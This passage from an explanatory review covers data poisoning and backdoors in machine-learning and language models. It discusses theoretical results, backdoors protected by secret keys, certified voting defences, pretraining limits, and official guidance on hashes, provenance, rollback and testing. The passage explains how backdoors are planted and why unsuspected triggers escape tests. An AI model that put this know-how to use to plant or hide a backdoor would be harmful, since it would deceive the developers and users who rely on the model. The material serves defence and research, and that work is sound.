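Under these assumptions, if the capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, some backdoor attack succeeds with high probability. The number of poisoned examples it needs doesn't depend on how much clean data there is. If the capacity is zero, no such attack can succeed. The result about the number of poisoned examples fits the later finding that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, though the theorem concerns much simpler models.

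A linear classifier has zero capacity when clean data fills the whole space of possible inputs. Language models are far from that, because they have billions of parameters and most possible strings of words never appear in their training data. The theorems do not strictly apply to them, since a language model chooses among thousands of next tokens and does not predict its training text perfectly. Still, it is hard to see how a useful language model could have zero capacity.

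Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out poison and training a safe model on poisoned data are nearly the same problem. A safe model here is one that gives correct answers even when any trigger from a known set is present. If up to a third of the data is poisoned and a filter can remove enough poison while keeping nearly all the clean examples, the developer can train a safe model. Conversely, any training method that withstands a given share of poison, up to a third, can be turned into a filter for half that share.

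The proof assumes that the developer knows every trigger the attacker might use, so it does not show that the problem of filtering is always unavoidable. For pictures, the set of triggers might be all changes below a certain size. Nobody can write down such a set for text, where a trigger can be a word, a topic or a style. The equivalence concerns how much data each task needs, and it extends to computing time only if the developer can efficiently train a model against all the triggers at once.

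### Can a trigger stay secret?

A company that trains a model for someone else can hide a backdoor better than an outsider who only poisons the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that a malicious trainer can protect with a secret key. In some cases, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one unless the tester can break standard encryption.

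In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection through false labels alone. To plant a rule for recognising triggers, the attacker has to supply enough examples for the model to learn it. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can therefore train another model to learn any rule the attacker can plant this way.

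Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In another version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both groups of models then did no better than guessing on new lists, although the backdoored models had memorised most of the lists they were trained on.

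The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model and already has representative examples of the trigger, which a developer who suspects a hidden backdoor usually lacks. Kaneko also used a search tool to find likely triggers. It worked well when the trigger was a few words that all had to appear together, but usually failed when there were ten words. The tool searched for inputs that would produce the attacker's exact response, so it had to be given that response. The theorem is therefore most useful after an incident, when a developer has seen the backdoor activate and wants to block new versions of the trigger.

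### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a developer might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to washing your hands without knowing which germs are on them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers which wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* reliably, a user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x + u* and *y − u*, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out *u*. Because each question is random, an attacker who knows a bad input can't make the user ask about it. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so if the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right.

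Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for models if the true labels nearly follow a simple mathematical rule, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The developer doesn't need to trust the model or look inside it. But nobody knows of such a rule for recognising spam, let alone for writing a good answer to a question.

### Limiting the damage

A **certified defence** comes with a mathematical limit on what poisoning can do. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated such a limit for developers who remove outliers and then train a simple classifier. Let *F* be the set of all examples that the filter would accept, and *ε* the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The model's average loss on clean data is then at most about

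*U(θ) = (average loss on clean training data) + ε × (highest loss of any example in F)*

for any choice of parameters *θ*. Suppose that some choice gives an average clean loss of 0.05, and that no example the filter accepts has a loss above 1.5. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5, or 0.095. This holds for every attack because training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the result can't be worse than this choice. The developer searches for the *θ* that gives the lowest limit.

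The limit is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for losses on training data and new data to be similar, and that filtering out clean outliers does not change the model much. The method also requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks because their training can end in many different solutions.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that knew the true centre of each class. With 30% poison, they could certify an error of at most 7% for telling handwritten ones from sevens and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The worst attack they found caused an error of 4%. For film reviews, however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because reviews contain so many irrelevant words that an attacker has many ways to get poison past the filter.

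A real filter has to estimate the centres from poisoned data. With such a filter, the researchers could certify good results on the two image datasets only up to about 5% poison. At 30% poison, their attack shifted the estimated centres and raised the error on handwritten digits from 1% to 40%. They recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, because the calculation needs clean data that a developer under attack would not have.

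### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to guarantee individual answers without clean data and without any limit on what the poison looks like. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all *k* models and return the answer with the most votes.

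Suppose that 150 of 250 models output "spam", 60 output "wanted" and 40 output "unsure". Each poisoned example falls in only one part, so it can affect only one model. In the worst case, it changes that model's vote from "spam" to "wanted", which reduces the lead of 90 votes by two. After 45 poisoned examples in 45 different parts, the vote is tied at 105 each.

More generally, let *n₁* be the number of votes for the winner and *n₂* the number for a rival. If an attacker adds *ρ* examples, the winner loses at most *ρ* votes and the rival gains at most *ρ*. The winner is safe as long as

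*n₁ − ρ ≥ n₂ + ρ + t*

where *t* is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if the rival would. The largest number of added examples that is certain not to change the answer is therefore

*ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋*

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 150 votes against 60, this gives 45 if "spam" wins ties, so overturning the result would take at least 46 poisoned examples. If "wanted" wins ties, it gives 44, and 45 could be enough. Levine and Feizi fix the rule for ties in advance by numbering the answers and choosing the lower number. The developer applies the formula to every rival and uses the lowest result.

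Removing a training example also counts as one change. Altering one counts as two, because the old version disappears from one part of the data and the new version may appear in another. The 45 changes in the example therefore cover 45 added messages but only 22 altered ones.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer assigned examples by their position in a list, inserting one at the top would move all the others to different parts. Training on the same data must also produce the same model every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed.

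The developer can count the votes even if the training data is already poisoned. If the formula gives 45 and the data contains at most 45 added examples, the answer is the same as it would have been without them. The answer can still be wrong, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

### What the guarantee costs

With more parts, the vote can tolerate more poison, but each model has less to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured how many changes the method could tolerate while at least half of all test pictures still had a correct and certified answer:

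| Dataset | Parts | Changes tolerated | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Total training time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 pictures | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 pictures | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.2 hours |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 2.7 hours |
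| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |

The result for handwritten digits is impressive, but digits are easy to recognise from a few examples. On CIFAR-10, the method tolerated only nine changes, while Tran and colleagues planted a backdoor in the same dataset with 250 pictures. Accuracy was also far below the 92.6% that Dey and Islam reached with an ordinary model, though they used a different network. Using more parts made the CIFAR-10 results worse because the models became too inaccurate to agree.

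If an attacker can change only labels, the guarantee reduces accuracy much less. The models can share features learned from all the pictures without their labels, so the developer needs to split only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and was 89.0% accurate.

Later researchers have tried to use the same data more effectively. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, in a fixed pattern that still limits the example's influence. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train on random samples of the data and add random noise. This lets them certify robustness against attackers who make limited changes to examples, labels and test inputs.

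Other methods avoid splitting and calculate how far poison could move a single model's parameters. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) points out that most such calculations for neural networks use approximations that make the certificates incomplete, meaning the methods can fail to certify a safe model.

### Does voting stop backdoors?

Researchers disagree about whether these guarantees cover backdoors. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) says methods that split the data can't be used to reason about backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says these methods do protect against backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

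The formula supports the latter view, because the calculation is the same for a message containing "plimberwick" as for any other. If the vote on that message is 150 to 60, up to 44 or 45 poisoned examples could not have changed the answer, whether or not anyone recognises the trigger. But the developer can check this only once the message arrives. Certificates for ordinary test messages don't cover messages with an unknown trigger, on which the vote might be much closer. The method also can't help if the trigger would fool even a model trained on clean data, as a sticker covering most of a traffic sign might.

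### Voting on what a language model writes

A language model produces a long series of tokens, and changing one can change all the later ones. Two answers can also differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore certifies two properties. **Stability** means that poison can't change the output, and **validity** means that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

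Validity is easier to guarantee. In the earlier vote of 150, 60 and 40, an attacker who wants any change can make the runner-up win with about 45 poisoned examples. Making the third answer win takes about 55, because it starts with only 40 votes. For text, the models can vote on each token in turn or on whole phrases. Voting on phrases is faster, but small differences in wording split the vote and weaken the guarantee.

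Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on an agent that chooses which software tool to use. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. That count is close to the maximum for 500 models, so the vote must have been nearly unanimous.

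The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. However, the method's drawbacks should be measured against a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times as fast, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 changes.

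The guarantees were much weaker for chatbots trained on people's preferences, where the researchers used only 20 models. Simple voting guaranteed the first token of the answer for 86% to 95% of prompts with one change to the data, but for only 10% to 46% with nine. A more elaborate voting system raised the figure for nine changes to between 42% and 62%, but even then the guaranteed text was only about one token long on average.

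Voting can still help when there is no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 models can be certified to withstand. Voting lowered the attack success rate in every test, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. Each model's training data contained the same percentage of poison as the full dataset but only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, which may have been too few to teach the model the behaviour. However, they did not design this attack to defeat voting, and they describe backdoors with triggers as an open problem.

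### Why pretraining is so difficult

The guarantee for the tool-using agent covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models were copies of the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect all 500 votes. To protect against that, a developer would have to pretrain every model separately.

Suppose the developer wants to tolerate 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. This takes about 500 models, even if the vote is always unanimous. The largest model in those experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on about 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models leaves 520 million for each, enough for only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Training all the models at full size would require 130 trillion tokens, almost nine times as many as the FineWeb dataset contains, and 500 times the computing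 of a single model.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning a task takes at least *n* clean examples and the dataset has *N*, no method can tolerate more than about *N/n* poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, splitting the dataset, training a model on each part and having the models vote is already close to the best possible method, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible. For a language model that needs most of the available text to become fluent, the limit would be little more than one poisoned example.

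A developer could strengthen the guarantee by assigning documents to parts according to the website or account they came from. Everything from one source would then affect only one model, so the formula would apply to the number of hostile sources instead of the number of poisoned documents. This would protect against someone who fills a few websites with poisoned text, but not against someone who plants comments on thousands of unrelated sites.

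Voting also removes rare knowledge. Khaddaj and colleagues object to this kind of defence because many features that a model needs appear in only a few examples. A true fact found in ten documents can reach at most ten of the 500 models. The other 490 will usually outvote them, just as they would if the ten documents contained a planted lie.

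## What do official guidelines and laws ask for, and what do they add to filtering?

None of the main official documents on AI security sets a share of poisoned examples that a filter must catch. They call for checks on training data but let developers choose the method and the standard, which is understandable because no practical filter comes with a guarantee. Their more useful contribution is controls that work without anyone having to recognise poison, such as records of where data came from and ways to detect tampering.

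### Five documents and their legal force

The oldest of the five is NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which security agencies from 18 countries published together in November 2023. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is advice with no legal force. It is still in use, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) referred developers to it in October 2025.

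The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of its catalogue of attacks and defences in March 2025, and its web page lists a corrected version from April 2025. The catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes what each defence can do and where it fails, and states that its guidance is voluntary.

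NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) deals most directly with training data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, and the first version appeared in May 2025. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice but does not require them to follow it.

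The standards organisation ETSI adopted the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national ones. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, but a company has to meet the requirements only if it claims to follow the standard or if a contract or law obliges it to. Under EU law, a product that follows certain standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. EN 304 223 does not seem to have that status, since its entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation.

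Only the EU AI Act is law. Its Articles 10 and 15 apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and requires developers to manage how the data is collected, labelled and cleaned. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

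These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force a few days earlier, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to make the necessary standards and guidelines available to companies first.

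| Document | Legal force | What it asks for in data cleaning | Evidence it cites on poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, 2023 | Advice | "Appropriate" checks and sanitisation | No experiments |
| Vassilev and colleagues, 2025 | Voluntary | Describes filters and their limits | A large body of research |
| NSA, 2025 | Advice | Statistical filters, removal of duplicates, fact-checking | Mainly the study of web datasets by Carlini and colleagues |
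| ETSI, 2025 | Voluntary standard | Checks and sanitisation, repeated when a model learns from users | Other guidelines and standards |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, not yet applicable | Cleaning, and measures against poisoning | None |

None of the five requires an AI filter that reads the training data. Handcrafted rules appear in several places. ETSI, for example, suggests limiting how often customers can access a model, partly to keep attackers from poisoning it quickly. Human review has a smaller part. NSA recommends that dataset maintainers review any changed item, but warns that some malicious edits look valid to a human reader. Zeng and colleagues found the same with correctly labelled pictures.

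### Why there is no required detection rate

Words such as "appropriate" give developers wide discretion. Two developers could both say they had applied checks and sanitisation, even if one's filter caught 10% of a certain kind of poison and the other's caught 99%. The NSA calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and considers it impractical to prescribe exact methods while research is moving so fast. A required detection rate would also mean little unless the rule specified the attack.

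As a sensible alternative, NSA proposes that the makers of datasets and large models describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work. Customers could then compare suppliers. NSA also advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from *known* compromised data. Such a certificate is easier to give but is much weaker evidence, since a supplier that never looked for poison would not know of any.

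Some of the advice about filtering is out of date. NSA recommends adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poison and the model "forgets" it, when there are few poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues later found that training on much more clean text did not weaken their backdoor, and in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean data even activated a backdoor. The advice still holds for poisoning that depends on the percentage of poisoned data, but a developer usually doesn't know which kind is present.

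The document also recommends combining several different models so that poison affects only some of them. For this to work, the models must learn from separate parts of the data, as in Levine and Feizi's voting method.

### How a hash check works

Hashes can also reveal tampering. This requires a **cryptographic hash**, a number calculated from a file by a method for which nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop changes the beginning to ef537f25.

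Suppose a company buys 100,000 labelled messages for its spam filter. The check has three steps:

1. On 1 March, the supplier finishes the file, calculates its hash and publishes the result.
2. On 1 May, the company downloads the file and calculates the hash again.
3. If the two numbers match, the company uses the file. If they differ, it discards the file.

An attacker wants to add 300 messages that contain "plimberwick". With invented hashes, there are three possible outcomes:

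| When the attacker adds the messages | Published hash | Company's hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4b1e… | 4b1e… | The company accepts a clean file |
| April, on the download server | 4b1e… | 90c7… | The company rejects the file |
| February, while the supplier is collecting messages | e25a… | e25a… | The company accepts a poisoned file |

In the last case, the supplier calculated the hash from a file that already contained the poison, so the hashes match. A hash check detects practically all changes made after publication, but none of the poison that was there from the start. It also can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones. If a website compresses a picture again to save space, the hash changes and the developer loses a good picture.

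Hash checks suit the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, which link to expired domains. The NSA recommends that maintainers of such datasets publish a hash for every item, and that users check each item against its hash as they download it. Text that a developer's own crawler collects has no earlier approved version to compare it with.

### Signatures and access control

An attacker who controls the supplier's website could replace both the file and the published hash. A **digital signature** guards against this. The supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker can't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

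NSA recommends that the creator sign the original dataset and that everyone who later changes it sign their own revision. It also recommends that developers check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database. NCSC advises developers to publish hashes or signatures for models and datasets as soon as training ends. ETSI requires hashes for any model components that a developer gives to others.

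Martin R's *Thinking about the security of AI systems* describes an attack on ordinary software. In December 2022, someone uploaded malicious files to a public code library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. Installation programs normally chose the public library over PyTorch's own, so many users installed the fake version. A program that required the genuine component's hash would have rejected it.

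A signature identifies who approved a file but doesn't show that the file is clean. A dishonest contractor can sign poisoned examples with a valid key. The signature still helps afterwards, because it links those examples to the contractor and makes it easy to find everything else the contractor supplied.

Access control limits who can make changes. ETSI requires separate environments for developing and adjusting models, with each person or program given only the access it needs. If 200 employees can edit a fine-tuning dataset but only five need to, removing edit access from the other 195 means that their stolen passwords can't be used to change the data. This doesn't prevent poisoning through the five remaining accounts or through public comments that a crawler collects.

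### Finding poison through its source

ETSI acknowledges that filtering has limits and expects developers to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It therefore requires them to document where their public training data came from, how they obtained it and how they used it. It recommends recording at least the web address of each page and the date and time of collection.

Suppose a gardening website announces in June that an attacker controlled it from 3 to 17 March. A developer who recorded each page's address and collection date can find and remove everything collected from the site between those dates, including pages that looked harmless, without having to recognise the poison in the text. If the developer had recorded only addresses, they would have to remove everything from the site or guess which pages were affected, and without addresses they could not search for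 the site's pages at all.

The NSA recommends keeping the record in a signed ledger that people can only add to, so that an attacker can't rewrite it unnoticed. Each lasting change to an item, such as cropping a picture, gets a new entry.

Provenance records help against an attack only if someone reports it, and they contain only the details saved during collection. If an attacker plants a comment on a newspaper's website, the recorded web address identifies the newspaper but not the commenter. A developer who also stored user names could search for the attacker's other comments, but the attacker can use a new name for each one.

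If the developer notices bad behaviour before knowing its source, they have to trace it back to the data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a technique for this called poison forensics, which starts from an attack detected in a finished model and identifies the training examples responsible. The developer can then use the provenance record to find what else came from the same place.

Provenance can also help before training. For web data, the NSA recommends trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many sites. Developers usually remove duplicates, so they would need to count the websites before doing that. The test would also discard true information that appears on only one site, and an attacker could pass it by posting the same comment on thousands of sites.

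The advice about Wikipedia is more practical. NSA suggests copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for editors to review them, to stop attackers from timing their edits. If editors usually reverse a bad edit within 30 minutes, and the page is copied at a random moment in a two-week period, a single bad edit would have about a 0.15% chance of being in the copy.

### Going back to an earlier version

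Deleting poisoned data after training doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it, so the developer has to retrain the model or restore an earlier version. ETSI requires version control for data and models and recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state".

This is most useful for models that keep learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on two such systems. Around 2016, attackers made several large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, sending millions of emails so that later malicious messages would get through. In the other case, someone submitted many similar versions of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, which caused it to misclassify that type. Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as a third, more doubtful case.

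Suppose a spam filter trains every night and the company keeps a copy of each night's data and model. On 20 June, staff find that poisoned reports began to arrive on 10 June. They can restore the 9 June model within minutes, then remove the poisoned reports and train on the rest of the data from those ten days. If they had kept only the latest model, they would have to run the poisoned filter or none at all while they trained a new one.

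Restoring an earlier version is much harder after pretraining. Developers usually shuffle the documents, so poison from one website is scattered through the whole run. If an attacker planted 250 documents, a copy of the model saved halfway through may already have been trained on about 125 of them, which might still be enough for a backdoor. The safest response would be to remove the documents and start again, which could cost as much as the original training.

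Rollback also requires a clean version of the model. If the data was poisoned from the start, every saved version may contain the backdoor.

### What tests after training can show

All of these controls can fail, and a company that downloads a finished model can't apply most of them to the original data. The guidelines therefore also recommend or require tests of the model itself. NCSC advises developers to release a model only after a security evaluation, which can include standard tests and **red teaming** (people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave). ETSI requires security testing before release, and companies must repeat evaluations on any released model they plan to use. It also recommends independent testers and new tests after every major update.

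Tests are good at finding indiscriminate poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks usually cause a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy, but they prefer to prevent the damage during training. Tests can also confirm a specific suspicion, for example that "plimberwick" is a trigger.

Tests are much weaker against a backdoor that nobody suspects. If a filter handles 3,000 ordinary messages without a mistake, the tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate on such messages is below 0.1%. This bound does not apply to messages that contain the trigger, because the sample had none, and testing 3 million ordinary messages would not change that.

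A developer can search for a small change that flips the model's answers, or train a separate program to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. The second method first requires training thousands of example models. Vassilev and colleagues point out that researchers designed most defences of this kind for image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. A trigger such as a writing style or a subject would be harder to find. For language models, researchers are also trying to identify backdoors in the model's internal numbers.

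Developers can keep testing a model after release by watching for changes in its behaviour. The NSA suggests that slow changes usually come from drift, where the world gradually becomes different from the training data, while sudden, dramatic changes are more likely to come from an attack. This distinction may help with a spam filter under heavy attack. But a backdoor causes no change until someone uses the trigger, and a patient attacker could poison a model slowly enough to resemble drift.

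Vassilev and colleagues reasonably conclude that designers should treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system. For example, an assistant that reads customers' emails need not be able to delete their accounts. If tests miss a backdoor in the assistant, the attacker can do only what the assistant is allowed to do.

### What developers disclose

Few outsiders can check whether the leading developers follow this advice. O'Brien and colleagues found in an August 2025 review that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had given no precise details of how they filter pretraining data. That falls short of the evidence the NSA had asked for three months earlier. But the review was about harmful content, so it doesn't establish what the companies do about poisoned data, and they may have published more since.

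Fine-tuning services, such as OpenAI's, are also opaque. Anthropic helped run the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, but they did not use Anthropic's commercial models.

Developers of open models reveal much more. The filters for Olmo 3 and StarCoder2 are public, so Graf and colleagues could measure how many planted comments got past Olmo 3's filters, and Zhang and colleagues could measure how much faulty code got past StarCoder2's.

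A developer who worries that publishing a filter's details would help attackers could keep the exact thresholds private and publish only the filter's false positive rate and its detection rates for several known attacks. Independent testers could check the figures under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would then know how well the filter works against those attacks, though not against new ones.
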